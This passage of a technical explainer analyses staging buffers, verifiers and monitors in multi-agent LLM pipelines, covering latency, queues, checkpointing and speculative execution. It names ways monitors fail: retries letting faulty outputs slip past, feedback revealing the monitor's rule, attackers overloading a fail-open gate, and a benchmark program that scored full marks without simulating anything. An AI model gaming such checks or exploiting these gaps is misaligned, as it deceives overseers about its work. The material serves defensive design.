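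The failures in the recovery tests were also easy to repair, because Asthana and colleagues removed one required field from a stage's output and the error message identified it. A message that a cost doesn't match the filing gives the researcher less information about how to fix the error. And if a stage fails because its input was wrong, it will probably fail again when rerun on the same input.

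### Sending a failure back to its cause

In DataFarm, a coding agent reconstructs a scene from one recording of a robot, writes a controller that performs the task in a simulator, and has a video model turn the simulated runs into realistic footage. After each attempt at a stage, a verifier other than the producer issues a receipt marked pass, reject or abstain. Work advances only on a pass with no failed checks. Rejections and abstentions stay on record and count against the stage's budget. DataFarm can also send a failure back to a stage before the one where it appeared.

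A rejection can include the earliest stage responsible for the fault. The system then invalidates that stage's result and everything that depends on it, keeps the old attempts, and restarts from that stage. A separate limit on how many times the whole plan can return to an earlier stage prevents two stages from sending work back to each other forever.

Suppose the monitor at the end of the Boeing pipeline finds that the growth rate doesn't follow from the filing. Rerunning only the reviewer would be useless, because it would receive the same draft. Under DataFarm's rule, the failure goes back to the researcher if the cost was wrong, or to the analyst if only the division was wrong. Everything after that point runs again.

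The rule depends on a correct diagnosis. Sending a failure back too few steps repeats the fault, while sending it back too many discards good work. A provenance record narrows the search by showing which earlier outputs went into the faulty one. Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, for example, is designed to detect unsupported content in multi-step workflows and trace where it came from. If the diagnosis is still unclear, going back further is usually safer, as long as the budget allows it.

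### When the verdict is unclear

An abstention means that the monitor can't determine whether the output is right. Returning the output to the producer makes little sense, because no fault has been found. It is usually better to change the monitor's input, such as by giving it the page of the filing that it couldn't find. In Xia and colleagues' evaluation, one judge abstained on steps that had arrived blank. The right response was to repair the packets, since rerunning the agents would have changed nothing.

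*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* sets out more detailed rules. The runtime accepts a claim that a task is finished only if eleven conditions hold, including sufficient evidence, a clear owner, up-to-date information and no unresolved objection. If any of them fails, the claim does not go through, and the runtime records one of three outcomes:

- **Blocked:** the claim isn't acceptable yet, but someone can still repair it within the task.
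- **Failed:** the current line of work can't safely continue, so it stops or goes to a person who decides whether to roll it back.
- **Skipped:** verification ran and did not release the claim, but the runtime hasn't yet decided between repairing and stopping.

The third outcome keeps undecided cases in the log so that they don't look like missing data. A blocked claim needs a recovery record before anyone can resubmit it. The record states the error type, the number of retries so far, the next action and who is responsible for it. Without a named owner, a blocked output can sit in the buffer indefinitely because everyone assumes someone else is handling it.

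The work is a case study of one system and doesn't compare it with a version that has no gate. Of 1,801 recorded verification events, 1,784 came from tests or other non-production activity. The 17 production events were nine successes and eight blocked claims. All eight blocked claims had the same generic reason, so the log doesn't record what was wrong with each one. Engineers need a specific reason for every refusal to improve a buffer.

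The study also shows that escalating every doubt can waste reviewers' time. Alongside the gate, the team ran an advisory checker that could not block anything. It marked 518 of 2,044 cases as risky, but only two counted as correctly flagged, and the team kept the checker advisory. If a person had reviewed every flagged case, nearly all of those reviews would have been unnecessary.

DataFarm lets its coordinating agent escalate to a human only about the user's intention, facts about the device, or access that the agent can't obtain by itself, and the agent has to list specific questions. Under this rule, an agent in the Boeing pipeline could ask "Which fiscal year should the report cover?" but couldn't make a general request to look over the figures.

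### Why retries select for errors the monitor misses

Each retry is another chance for the producer to return a correct answer, or a wrong one that the monitor fails to detect. The system stops as soon as an output passes, so it counts either one as a success.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that an attempt passes at all. If attempts at a given task are independent, the probability of releasing a correct output within N attempts is

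P(correct release) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1, but the result never exceeds a/s, the share of passing outputs that are correct. More attempts raise the chance that some output passes without making a passing output more likely to be correct.

Retries would leave the faulty share of released outputs unchanged if every task were equally hard, but real tasks vary, and the hard ones use most of the retries. Suppose the monitor from the previous section, which catches 80 percent of faulty outputs and rejects 5 percent of sound ones, checks outputs from 900 easy tasks with a 2 percent fault rate and 100 hard tasks with an 82 percent fault rate. The average fault rate is still 10 percent, so the results for a single attempt match the earlier example.

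| Attempts allowed | Sound outputs released | Faulty outputs released | Faulty share of releases | Tasks with nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 125 |
| 2 | 921 | 31 | 3.3% | 48 |
| 3 | 932 | 38 | 4.0% | 30 |
| No limit | 947 | 53 | 5.3% | 0 |

The second attempt adds 66 sound outputs and 11 faulty ones, while the third adds 11 sound and 7 faulty. If releasing a faulty output does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, even the second attempt isn't worth making. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in training data for mathematics, where heavy sampling lets in wrong solutions to hard problems that fewer samples would have left out.

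Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested retries on programming problems. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the monitor and a larger set of hidden tests to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and some of those models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. The models are old now, but the limit applies to newer models too because it comes from wrong programs that the monitor passes.

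An output that wrongly passes verification can be far from correct. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), an audit of a set of programming tasks, describes a task that asked for a fluid flow simulation. A 134-line program with no simulation grid received full marks. It calculated the known solutions printed in the task's specification and set one of the error measurements to zero.

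Feedback can make the problem worse, because the reasons for a rejection reveal what the monitor checks. If the researcher agent receives only the rule that its figure must appear in the filing, it may submit last year's cost, which appears there too. Useful feedback describes the fault, such as a figure from the wrong year, without revealing the monitor's exact rule.

One way to address this problem is to use a different check for the final decision. In DataFarm, the agent that writes the robot's controller gets a verdict on each trial run but can't read the judge's code. The controller must then pass a final check from starting positions that the agent couldn't use during development. This makes it harder to fit the controller to the test, but it can't catch a fault that the test doesn't cover. In one run, four of the five approved drumming episodes exceeded the robot's joint speed limit,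 which the review hadn't checked. In another run with a different model, a reviewer noticed the same fault and rejected all five episodes.

Asking more judges is less dependable. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose one judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and a majority of several judges accepts 95 and 35 percent. If half the answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75 to 73 percent, because wrong acceptances grow by a larger factor than right ones. Real judges showed this pattern on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

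Iyengar proposes setting the number of attempts and checks from a small pilot with known answers. His method estimates how difficulty varies between tasks and how often the monitor errs, then picks the combination with the best predicted result. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. However, the method treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. A team that uses a buffer because wrong answers do more harm than missing ones would have to give wrong answers more weight, which would usually mean fewer attempts.

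The runtime can also store the attempt number with each output and apply more scrutiny to approvals on later attempts. In the example above, 2.3 percent of the outputs that pass on the first attempt are faulty, compared with 14 percent on the second and 40 percent on the third. A reviewer with time to check only a few outputs would find more errors among approved third attempts than in a random sample of approvals.

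Repeated rejections may also mean that the monitor is wrong. The audit that found the fluid-flow program identified 28 defects in its verifiers, and 24 of them caused correct work to fail. In all but one of the 28 cases, the auditors first blamed the model. When a step runs out of attempts, the person who takes over should therefore check the monitor's rule as well as the rejected outputs.

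## The cost of waiting: delay, money and stalled pipelines

A strict staging buffer makes the consumer wait for a verdict even when the output was fine all along. In a chain, the checking times add up:

time for the run = Σ (working time of step i + checking time of step i)

If each of the four agents in the Boeing pipeline works for 20 seconds and each check takes 5, the report arrives after 100 seconds instead of 80. Each retry adds another 25 seconds for the agent's work and the check.

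At a join, the next agent can start only when the slowest branch has passed:

start of the joining step = maximum over branches of (working time + checking time)

Suppose three researchers run in parallel, taking 10, 14 and 30 seconds, and an analyst waits for all three. A 5-second check on each branch moves the analyst's start from 30 seconds to 35. The check on the fastest branch could take 25 seconds without delaying the analyst further, because the slowest researcher's figure doesn't pass its check until 35 seconds.

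A check that adds no delay can still need a lot of hardware. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes safety checks for a language model that works on encrypted requests. The checks could start before the model had written its 200-token answer and all finished before it did, so they added no delay. But one of them, Llama Guard, needed about 140 GiB of memory and a second GPU when it ran separately. Letting the two models share memory removed that need but cut the number of requests the system could hold from sixteen to eight. A monitor that checks a finished output can't start that early, so it avoids adding delay only if another branch of the pipeline is slower.

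Occasional slow checks also delay joins. In one version of the prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the median check took 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent took 326 milliseconds or more. If ten branches each need such a check and slow checks occur independently, about 10 percent of joins have to wait for at least one slow check.

### Queues at the monitor

When many pipelines share a monitor, outputs also wait for each other. The simplest queueing model assumes one monitor that checks one output at a time, in order of arrival. Outputs arrive independently at a steady average rate, checking times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), and no output leaves the queue early. If s is the average checking time and ρ is the load, the share of the time that the monitor is busy, then

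average time to a verdict = s / (1 − ρ)

The table applies this to a monitor that needs 2 seconds per output. The last column assumes the monitor runs on one GPU at $1.70 an hour, an eighth of the price Ro and colleagues give for their eight-GPU server.

| Load | Outputs per minute | Average time to a verdict | Average number held | Price of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 s | 1 | $1.89 |
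| 80% | 24 | 10 s | 4 | $1.18 |
| 90% | 27 | 20 s | 9 | $1.05 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 40 s | 19 | $0.99 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 200 s | 99 | $0.95 |

Raising the load from 80 to 95 percent adds 19 percent more outputs but makes the average time four times as long. In this model, one output in twenty takes at least three times the average, which is 30 seconds at 80 percent load and two minutes at 95. Each check costs 19 percent more at 80 percent load than at 95, but the much shorter wait is usually worth it. A second monitor that takes outputs from the same queue helps even more. With 28.5 outputs a minute, it cuts the average time from 40 seconds to 2.6.

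Retries add to the monitor's load. The monitor in the earlier examples rejects 125 of every 1,000 outputs. If the producer resubmits each rejected output once, a load of 85 percent from first attempts rises to almost 96 percent, and the average time rises from 13 seconds to 46.

Time in the buffer depends on the spread of checking times as well as their average. If every check took exactly 2 seconds, the average time in the buffer at 95 percent load would be 21 seconds instead of 40. If a program handled nine checks in ten within 0.1 seconds and a language model took 19.1 seconds for the tenth, the average check would still take 2 seconds. But even at 80 percent load, an output would spend about 38 seconds in the buffer, because quick checks would wait behind slow ones. A separate queue for the slow checks avoids this. Waits are also longer than the formula predicts when outputs arrive in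 bursts, for example when an orchestrator starts twenty workers at once and they all finish together.

Batching raises a monitor's capacity but can delay individual outputs. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes a small classifier that scans tool results before an agent reads them. On one processor core, the classifier took 39 milliseconds to scan a single result and about 20 milliseconds per result in batches of 32, so batching roughly doubles what the core can handle. But a full batch takes about 0.64 seconds to scan, and if ten results arrive per second, the first one has already waited about 3 seconds for the batch to fill. A better method is to batch whatever is in the queue when the monitor becomes free. Batches then stay small when traffic is light and grow only when there is a backlog.

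### How long checks take

A monitor's speed depends largely on how much text it writes and how many model calls it makes. The rules in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) are ordinary programs that match patterns or repair tool calls. The guard model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single token, allow or block, while the one in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 196 tokens per check. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guards for agents in a simulated physical world, and some of those guards make several model calls or run a debate between models. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how long people take to decide on an agent's requests for approval.

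| Monitor | Time | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Program rules | 0.11 to 0.26 ms on average per call | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Guard model, one-token answer | 19 to 25 ms median | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Small classifier on a processor core | 39 ms median | *AgentRedBench* |
| Guard model, about 196 tokens | 600 ms per call | *StepGuard* |
| Several model calls | 7.6 to 22.8 s on average per task | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
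| A person | 16.3 to 38.6 s median | Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues |

The hardware and tasks differ, so only large gaps in timing are meaningful. Model size also affects the delay. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares timings on the same type of GPU. The small Llama Prompt Guard 2 took about 9 milliseconds per input, while the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma took more than 57.

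A single model call often adds little delay compared with the agent's own work. StepGuard checked an average of 4.22 tool calls per task, which took 2.53 seconds, or about 7 percent of the task's total time. Persona Guardrail instead allotted the guard a fixed share of the application's response time, which meant nine in ten calls had to finish within 100 milliseconds. About 93 percent of the text in each request was the same instructions and policy, which a server can process once and reuse. A buffer's monitor can also benefit from this reuse if its prompt puts the fixed rules first and the held output last.

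These automated monitors, except for some of the program rules, look for attacks or unsafe content. A judge that compares a figure with Boeing's filing may have to read far more text, so it would probably take longer than a guard of the same size.

### When a more expensive verifier is worth it

Verifiers that produce new answers can be much slower than ones that only give a verdict. Ro and colleagues measured several kinds, each applied to a single output. Some had the same model or a larger one criticize the answer before it was revised. Others took the majority of several answers, compared answers from different models or held a debate. At worst, verification had 28.9 times the latency and 53.2 times the cost of an unverified step. The multiples are large partly because the producer had only 8 billion parameters, while one of the critics had 70 billion. They would be smaller if the same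 critic checked the output of a more expensive producer.

More expensive verifiers didn't reliably improve accuracy, and some reduced it. On a set of tool-use tasks, the producer was right 65.8 percent of the time without verification. Accuracy fell to 39.7 percent when a judge model wrote a new answer based on several attempts, but rose to 71.4 percent when the same judge only picked one of the attempts. Picking takes a single token, and it beat writing on all five benchmarks in that comparison, with either of two models as the judge. Ro and colleagues suggest that the judge's specialized training made it worse at following format instructions.

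To choose a verifier for a step, they score each candidate v on task τ by its utility:

U(v, τ) = P(v, τ) − λ × C(v, τ)

P is the gain in accuracy, C is the additional cost, and λ is the minimum gain in accuracy required per unit of cost. The figures below are invented, with P in percentage points and C as a multiple of the step's own cost.

| Verifier | P | C | U at λ = 0.1 | U at λ = 1 | U at λ = 5 |
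|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 4 | 0.1 | 3.99 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| One judge | 10 | 2 | 9.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Debate | 12 | 15 | 10.5 | −3 | −63 |

The debate is the best verifier only when money hardly matters. The judge is best at λ = 1, and the program is best at λ = 5. Since P and C depend on the task, Ro and colleagues trained a small model to predict the best verifier from the task's prompt. Their full system spent 26 percent less on verification than a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error.

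The formula has no term for time. Their system hides much of the delay by running later steps before the verdict arrives, but a strict buffer can't do that. A team using one should therefore subtract a second weighted term for the seconds added. P also gives every error the same weight. If some errors do much more harm than others, the reduction in expected harm is a better measure of the benefit.

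### Queues for human reviewers

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per decision can handle 120 an hour. Under the same queueing formula, a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time returns a verdict after two and a half minutes on average. But the formula assumes that someone is always on duty. Suppose 20 outputs arrive every hour, day and night, and one reviewer works eight hours a day. A day's outputs take only four hours to review, half the shift, but 320 are already waiting when the shift starts, and clearing them takes more than three hours because new ones keep arriving.

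Showing reviewers less makes them faster but can make them miss more. In the study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. One such request was to send an approved recipient a file the agent had built from data the user wanted kept private.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Violating requests approved | Sound requests refused |
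|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| The exact action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Also the restriction and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 14.2% |

The first two groups couldn't see the user's restriction, so their misses are unsurprising. The last two groups had the same facts, and the difference between their miss rates may be due to chance. But the clearer statement saved about 5 seconds per decision, which suggests that a buffer can shorten the queue for human review by organizing the evidence without removing any.

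Reviewers also become less careful as they approve more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts in a coding session. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing such prompts with its own automated check.

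The time per decision can understate the work if people also have to watch the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds but notes that users had to monitor the agent continuously to know when to step in. A buffer removes this need because a held output waits until the reviewer is ready. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers are still examining the outputs by tracking approval times, edits and rejections, and by inserting proposals with known errors that the system blocks from taking effect.

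### False rejections over a long run

A low rate of false rejections can still interrupt many runs. If the monitor rejects a share f of sound outputs, independently at each step, then

P(at least one false rejection in n steps) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a monitor wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound outputs, it will interrupt about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10) of ten-step runs in which every output was correct. To keep that share below 5 percent, the monitor could reject no more than about 0.5 percent of sound outputs. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a false-rejection rate of 0.4 percent, which Anthropic measured for its automated check on real traffic. That rate would interrupt 4 percent of ten-step runs, but a third of runs with 100 checked steps.

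People do worse on this measure. At the approval study's refusal rates of 8.3 to 14.2 percent, between 58 and 78 percent of sound runs with ten approvals would be refused at least once. These refusal rates are probably higher than in normal use, since half of the requests in the study were bad. False rejections also tend to cluster, so fewer runs stop than the formula predicts. For example, a monitor with a faulty rule about negative numbers will repeatedly interrupt the same few kinds of report but not the others.

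How much time and money an interruption wastes depends on whether the agent can recover by itself. OpenAI found that its coding agent, Codex, reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials by its automated reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. If a monitor wrongly rejected 5 percent of sound actions, each independently of the others, less than 1 percent of runs with 50 sound actions would reach this limit. But if a wrong rule made the monitor reject a sound action every time, an agent that kept resubmitting it would reach the limit on the third attempt. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, after which it asks the user to approve actions one by one.

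### Outages, timeouts and backlogs

Suppose a run has ten steps, each with its own monitor, and each monitor is available 99.9 percent of the time. If their outages are independent, all ten are working 99.0 percent of the time (0.999^10), so about 10 in 1,000 short runs hit an outage. If one shared monitor checks all ten steps, only 1 in 1,000 does. In a 30-day month, there are about 7 hours when at least one of the ten separate monitors is down, compared with 43 minutes for the shared one. But an outage of the shared monitor stops every pipeline at its next check, while an outage of one separate monitor stops only the runs that reach its step.

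Spare copies of a monitor are more useful than either arrangement. If either of two identical monitors can check an output, checking stops only when both are down, which happens one millionth of the time provided their outages are independent. Their outages aren't independent if both call the same model provider.

The effects of an outage last longer than the outage itself. If outputs keep arriving at the usual rate, then

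time to clear the backlog = length of the outage × ρ / (1 − ρ)

After 43 minutes without a monitor, a system at 80 percent load needs almost three hours to catch up, and one at 95 percent needs more than 13 hours. Work that has passed its deadline should leave the queue, because checking it delays outputs that someone can still use. The runtime can also block new runs once the buffer holds a set number of outputs.

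A timeout sets how long the runtime waits for a verdict. If it is too short, the runtime treats slow checks as outages. For the prompt filter with a median of 41 milliseconds, 1 percent of checks would exceed a limit of 326 milliseconds, nearly eight times the median, and about 10 percent of ten-step runs would include at least one such check. Resubmitting an output after a timeout can make a backlog worse, because the first request may still be in the queue. The runtime should therefore cancel the old request first and wait longer before each new attempt.

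A timeout shouldn't count as a rejection, because an agent that mistakes one for the other might rewrite a correct figure. Codex reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove that an action is unsafe.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

If the monitor is unavailable, the choice depends on how much harm the missing check would have prevented. Let q be the chance that the output is faulty and d the share of faults that the monitor catches. Holding the output is better when

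q × d × harm of a miss > cost of the wait

With a fault rate of 10 percent and a monitor that catches 80 percent of faults, holding outputs is worthwhile if a fault that gets through does more than 12.5 times as much harm as the wait. A wrong cost figure in a published financial report easily meets that condition when the wait is 43 minutes, but the same error in a first draft that an accountant will check line by line probably doesn't. The harm from waiting grows with the length of the outage, so a team can reasonably hold outputs for an hour and then call in a person.

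Random monitor outages add little to the total number of errors. In the earlier example, a working monitor approves 20 faulty outputs per 1,000. If the monitor is down 0.1 percent of the time and the buffer fails open, about one output in 1,000 goes out unchecked. On average, that adds 0.08 faulty outputs that the monitor would have caught. Improving the monitor would prevent far more ordinary errors than failing closed.

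The stronger case for failing closed is that outages may not be random. An attacker who can overload the monitor can choose when the gate opens and have a harmful output ready. An average is also a poor guide when a single miss could be disastrous. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

One option between the two is for the runtime to switch to a simpler monitor, such as a program that compares figures with the filing, and hold only the outputs the program can't check. If the buffer fails open, the runtime should record which outputs went out unchecked so the monitor can examine them once it is working again.

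### Saving a run that awaits approval

A run may have to wait for a reviewer overnight, so the runtime needs to save it and free the server for other work. Two widely used frameworks do this in different ways.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents a workflow as a graph of steps. A step can call an interrupt function, which saves the graph's state and waits indefinitely until the application resumes the run under the same identifier. The workflow therefore fails closed with no deadline unless the developer adds one.

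When the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, which can defeat a staging buffer. If the researcher's step calls a model, shows the answer to a reviewer and waits, the step calls the model again after the approval, and the new answer may differ from the approved one. To prevent this, the developer can produce the answer in one step, save it, and ask for approval in the next. LangChain's *Durable execution* also recommends wrapping model calls and other unpredictable operations in tasks, so that the framework reuses their saved results when it resumes.

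How much a crash destroys depends on when the framework saves:

| LangGraph setting | When it saves | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|
| "exit" | When the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person | All progress since the run started or last resumed |
| "async" | While the next step is running | Occasionally the latest save |
| "sync" | Before the next step starts | Only the step in progress |

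A pipeline with long steps and a buffer after each one should use "sync", because losing an approved output means paying again for both the work and the check. If three researcher agents run in parallel and one fails, LangChain keeps the results of the other two, and a restart reruns only the failed one.

When a tool call needs approval, the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, pauses the run, records the request instead of executing the call, and returns a state object. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the application can convert this object to text, store it in a database and resume the run later without keeping a server running. A reviewer can approve some pending calls and let those continue while the others wait. The stored text includes the application's own data, so developers should keep passwords and similar secrets out of it.

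The SDK's automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its automatic output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. In the Boeing pipeline, neither would cover what the researcher passes to the analyst. A developer could make that handoff a tool call and attach a check or an approval to it.

Crashes can also cause duplicates. If the runtime crashes after carrying out an approved step but before recording it, it may repeat the step after restarting. Two processes may also try to resume the same run. Diagrid's *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* claims that LangGraph has no built-in protection against this, though Diagrid sells a competing product. A buffer can avoid promoting an output twice by using a single database operation that succeeds only if the record is still pending, so a second verdict on the same version changes nothing. For actions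 outside the system, LangChain recommends idempotency keys, which are unique labels that let the receiving service recognize and ignore repeated requests.

Some frameworks leave more of the work of saving and resuming runs to the developer than others. In LlamaIndex's *Durable Workflows*, the application controls when snapshots happen by default, and a whole snapshot fails if the software can't convert a single value to text. An optional runtime records every step in a database and automatically resumes crashed runs.

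If a team updates its agents while an approval is pending, the new version may not be able to continue the saved run correctly. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each saved run and keeping the old version of the SDK installed alongside the new one until the runs saved under it have finished. Prices, stock levels and policies may also change during a long pause, so LangChain advises reading them again before the run acts on them.

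## Starting downstream work before the verdict

The runtime can start the next steps on a held output while the monitor is still checking it, and keep the results of those steps separate until the verdict arrives. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the monitor rejects the output, the runtime discards those results in a rollback.

Speculative execution lets consumers read a held output, which a strict buffer forbids. The buffer then guarantees only that nothing consumers derive from it reaches a user, a shared memory or an outside system until the monitor approves the output. The runtime still has to hold any action that a rollback couldn't undo, such as a payment.

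### How Sherlock runs ahead

Sherlock, the system that Ro and colleagues built, gives every step in a workflow one of five states: waiting, running, verifying, completed or failed. In the Boeing pipeline, a run would go like this:

1. The researcher finishes, and its step changes from running to verifying.
2. The runtime starts the verifier in the background and passes the held figure to the analyst at the same moment.
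3. The analyst calculates the growth rate. If it finishes before the verdict, the writer can start too.
4. If the verifier agrees with the figure, the researcher's step becomes completed and the later work stands.
5. If the verifier revises the figure, the researcher's step becomes failed. The runtime discards everything that depends on 71.2, passes on the corrected figure, and runs the analyst and the writer again.

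In Sherlock's table of states, a failed step moves to the completed state as soon as the runtime reruns it, without going through the verifying state again. The verifier's correction therefore reaches the analyst unchecked. Any buffer that releases its monitor's own replacements has the same weakness.

### How far to run ahead

Sherlock limits speculation to steps that can finish before the verdict arrives. Steps at the same distance downstream can run in parallel, so only the slowest at each level counts:

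Σ (longest working time at each level, from 1 to d) < checking time of the held output

The largest d that satisfies this is the furthest the runtime may go. The operator can also set a budget for the expected waste, which Ro and colleagues calculate as

expected waste = (1 − m) × Σ (cost of running step j + cost of checking step j)

The sum covers the steps that run early, and m is the match rate, the probability that the verifier agrees with the held output.

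Suppose a check takes 6 seconds and two steps of 2.5 seconds each follow it. Together they need 5 seconds, so both may start early. A strict buffer would take 6 + 5 = 11 seconds. With speculation, an approved output takes 6 seconds, because the later results are ready and waiting when the verdict arrives. If the verifier instead supplies a correction, the two steps have to run again and the total is 11 seconds. With an 80 percent approval rate,

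expected time = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 7 seconds

expected waste = 0.2 × (2.5 + 2.5) = 1 second of computation

This leaves out the checks on the two later steps, which Sherlock's formula would add to the waste. The result depends heavily on the approval rate:

| Approval rate | Expected time | Expected waste | Seconds saved per second wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.25 s | 0.25 s | 19 |
| 80% | 7 s | 1 s | 4 |
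| 50% | 8.5 s | 2.5 s | 1 |
| 10% | 10.5 s | 4.5 s | 0.11 |

The last column is the odds of approval, m / (1 − m). A team that values a second of waiting as much as a second of computation should speculate whenever approval is more likely than rejection.

The bottom row is realistic for some verifiers. Ro and colleagues found that most verifiers left the output unchanged in more than 60 to 80 percent of cases on instruction, coding and mathematics tasks. On tool-use tasks, some verifiers left it unchanged in only 10 to 13 percent of cases, so nearly all the early work would be wasted.

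With the monitor in the earlier examples, over a third of rollbacks would discard work that started from a sound output.

The rule is too cautious when checks are short. In the earlier timing example, each of the four Boeing agents works for 20 seconds and each check takes 5. No agent can finish within 5 seconds, so none can start early under the rule, and the report still takes 100 seconds. A runtime that started each agent anyway would finish in 85 seconds, because only the last check would add delay. If it cancelled an agent as soon as that agent's input was rejected, it would lose at most 5 seconds of the agent's work.

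When checks take a long time, several verdicts can be outstanding at once. A result can be kept only if every output it depends on passes. If three outputs each have an independent 87.5 percent chance of approval, all three pass 67 percent of the time.

Speculation also needs spare hardware. Ro and colleagues ran the main agent model on two of their server's eight GPUs and used the other six for the larger critic, a second agent model and the judge. This often let an agent and a verifier run at the same time. If they shared a GPU, the early work would slow down the check.

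### Time to finish and time to a verified result

Ro and colleagues compared Sherlock with and without speculation on three benchmarks: CoTCollection (multi-step instructions), OMEGA (mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). They measured the time until every step had run and the time until the final result had also passed verification. The table gives the reduction in each.

| Benchmark | Time until | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
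|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection | Execution ends | 51.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% | 67.7% |
| CoTCollection | Result is verified | 21.9% | 18.5% | 24.9% | 52.0% |
| OMEGA | Execution ends | 53.4% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 4.8% |
| OMEGA | Result is verified | 30.6% | 41.1% | 34.7% | 5.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Execution ends | 62.9% | 61.3% | 65.9% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Result is verified | 48.7% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 52.6% |

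When a staging buffer sits in front of a user, only the time to a verified result matters. Users would benefit from the larger reductions in execution time only if the application showed them provisional answers, which the buffer is supposed to prevent.

The mean reductions of 21.9, 30.6 and 48.7 percent are substantial, but some slow runs improve much less. On OMEGA, the 99th percentile fell by only 5.5 percent. Rollbacks are a possible cause, since a run with a rejected output can take as long as it would under a strict buffer. However, Sherlock discards all early work after any revision to either a mathematical answer or code, and the 99th percentile on LiveCodeBench, a code benchmark, fell by 52.6 percent, so rollbacks are probably not the whole explanation. A team with a firm deadline should plan for the time a strict buffer would take.

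### Keeping results that are "similar enough"

A verifier may rewrite an output without changing its meaning, in which case rerunning the later steps achieves nothing. Sherlock therefore uses selective rollback, which keeps the results of the later steps if the original and revised outputs are similar enough.

A language model could make this comparison, but each call takes 2 to 3 seconds. Ro and colleagues looked for a measure that takes less than 0.05 seconds and found that ROUGE-L worked best. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. They tested it on pairs of answers that a language model had labeled as equivalent or not. Their score is the chance that ROUGE-L rates a random equivalent pair as more similar than a random non-equivalent pair, so guessing would score 50 percent.

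| Task | ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 88% |
| Following instructions | 83% |
| Code | 56% |
| Mathematics | 35% |

Prose answers that share most of their words usually mean about the same thing, but two programs can do the same job with very different code, and changing one character can break a program. In mathematics, the score is below chance, so pairs that looked more alike were less likely to be equivalent. This could happen if verifiers often fixed a wrong answer by changing a few digits but wrote a new derivation when they agreed with the answer. Sherlock therefore uses ROUGE-L only for instruction and tool-use tasks, and always rolls back after a revision to code or mathematics.

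A financial report doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is prose, but its most important errors are numerical. "Boeing's cost of goods sold for the year was $71.2 billion" has eleven words. Changing the figure to $63.1 billion leaves the other ten unchanged, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.91. If the threshold were 0.9, the runtime would keep a growth rate that the analyst had calculated from the wrong cost.

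Keeping such results weakens the buffer's guarantee, because work that depends on text the monitor rejected goes forward if a word-matching program rates the correction as similar. Even at 88 percent, ROUGE-L would put about one in eight comparisons in the wrong order. Ro and colleagues don't report how often Sherlock kept a result it should have discarded.

Comparing structured fields would be safer. If the analyst receives only the cost, period and unit, and the revision changes none of them, the growth rate is still valid even if the surrounding sentence changes. If any of the three changes, the runtime rolls back.

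*VST* (2026) describes a system of two linked agent loops and distinguishes its guarantee from that of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them. Speculative decoding preserves the larger model's output distribution exactly. *VST* offers only what it calls a state-safety guarantee. Rejecting a draft returns the system to its exact previous state, but an accepted draft has only passed a set of quality tests and may differ from what the system would have produced without speculation.

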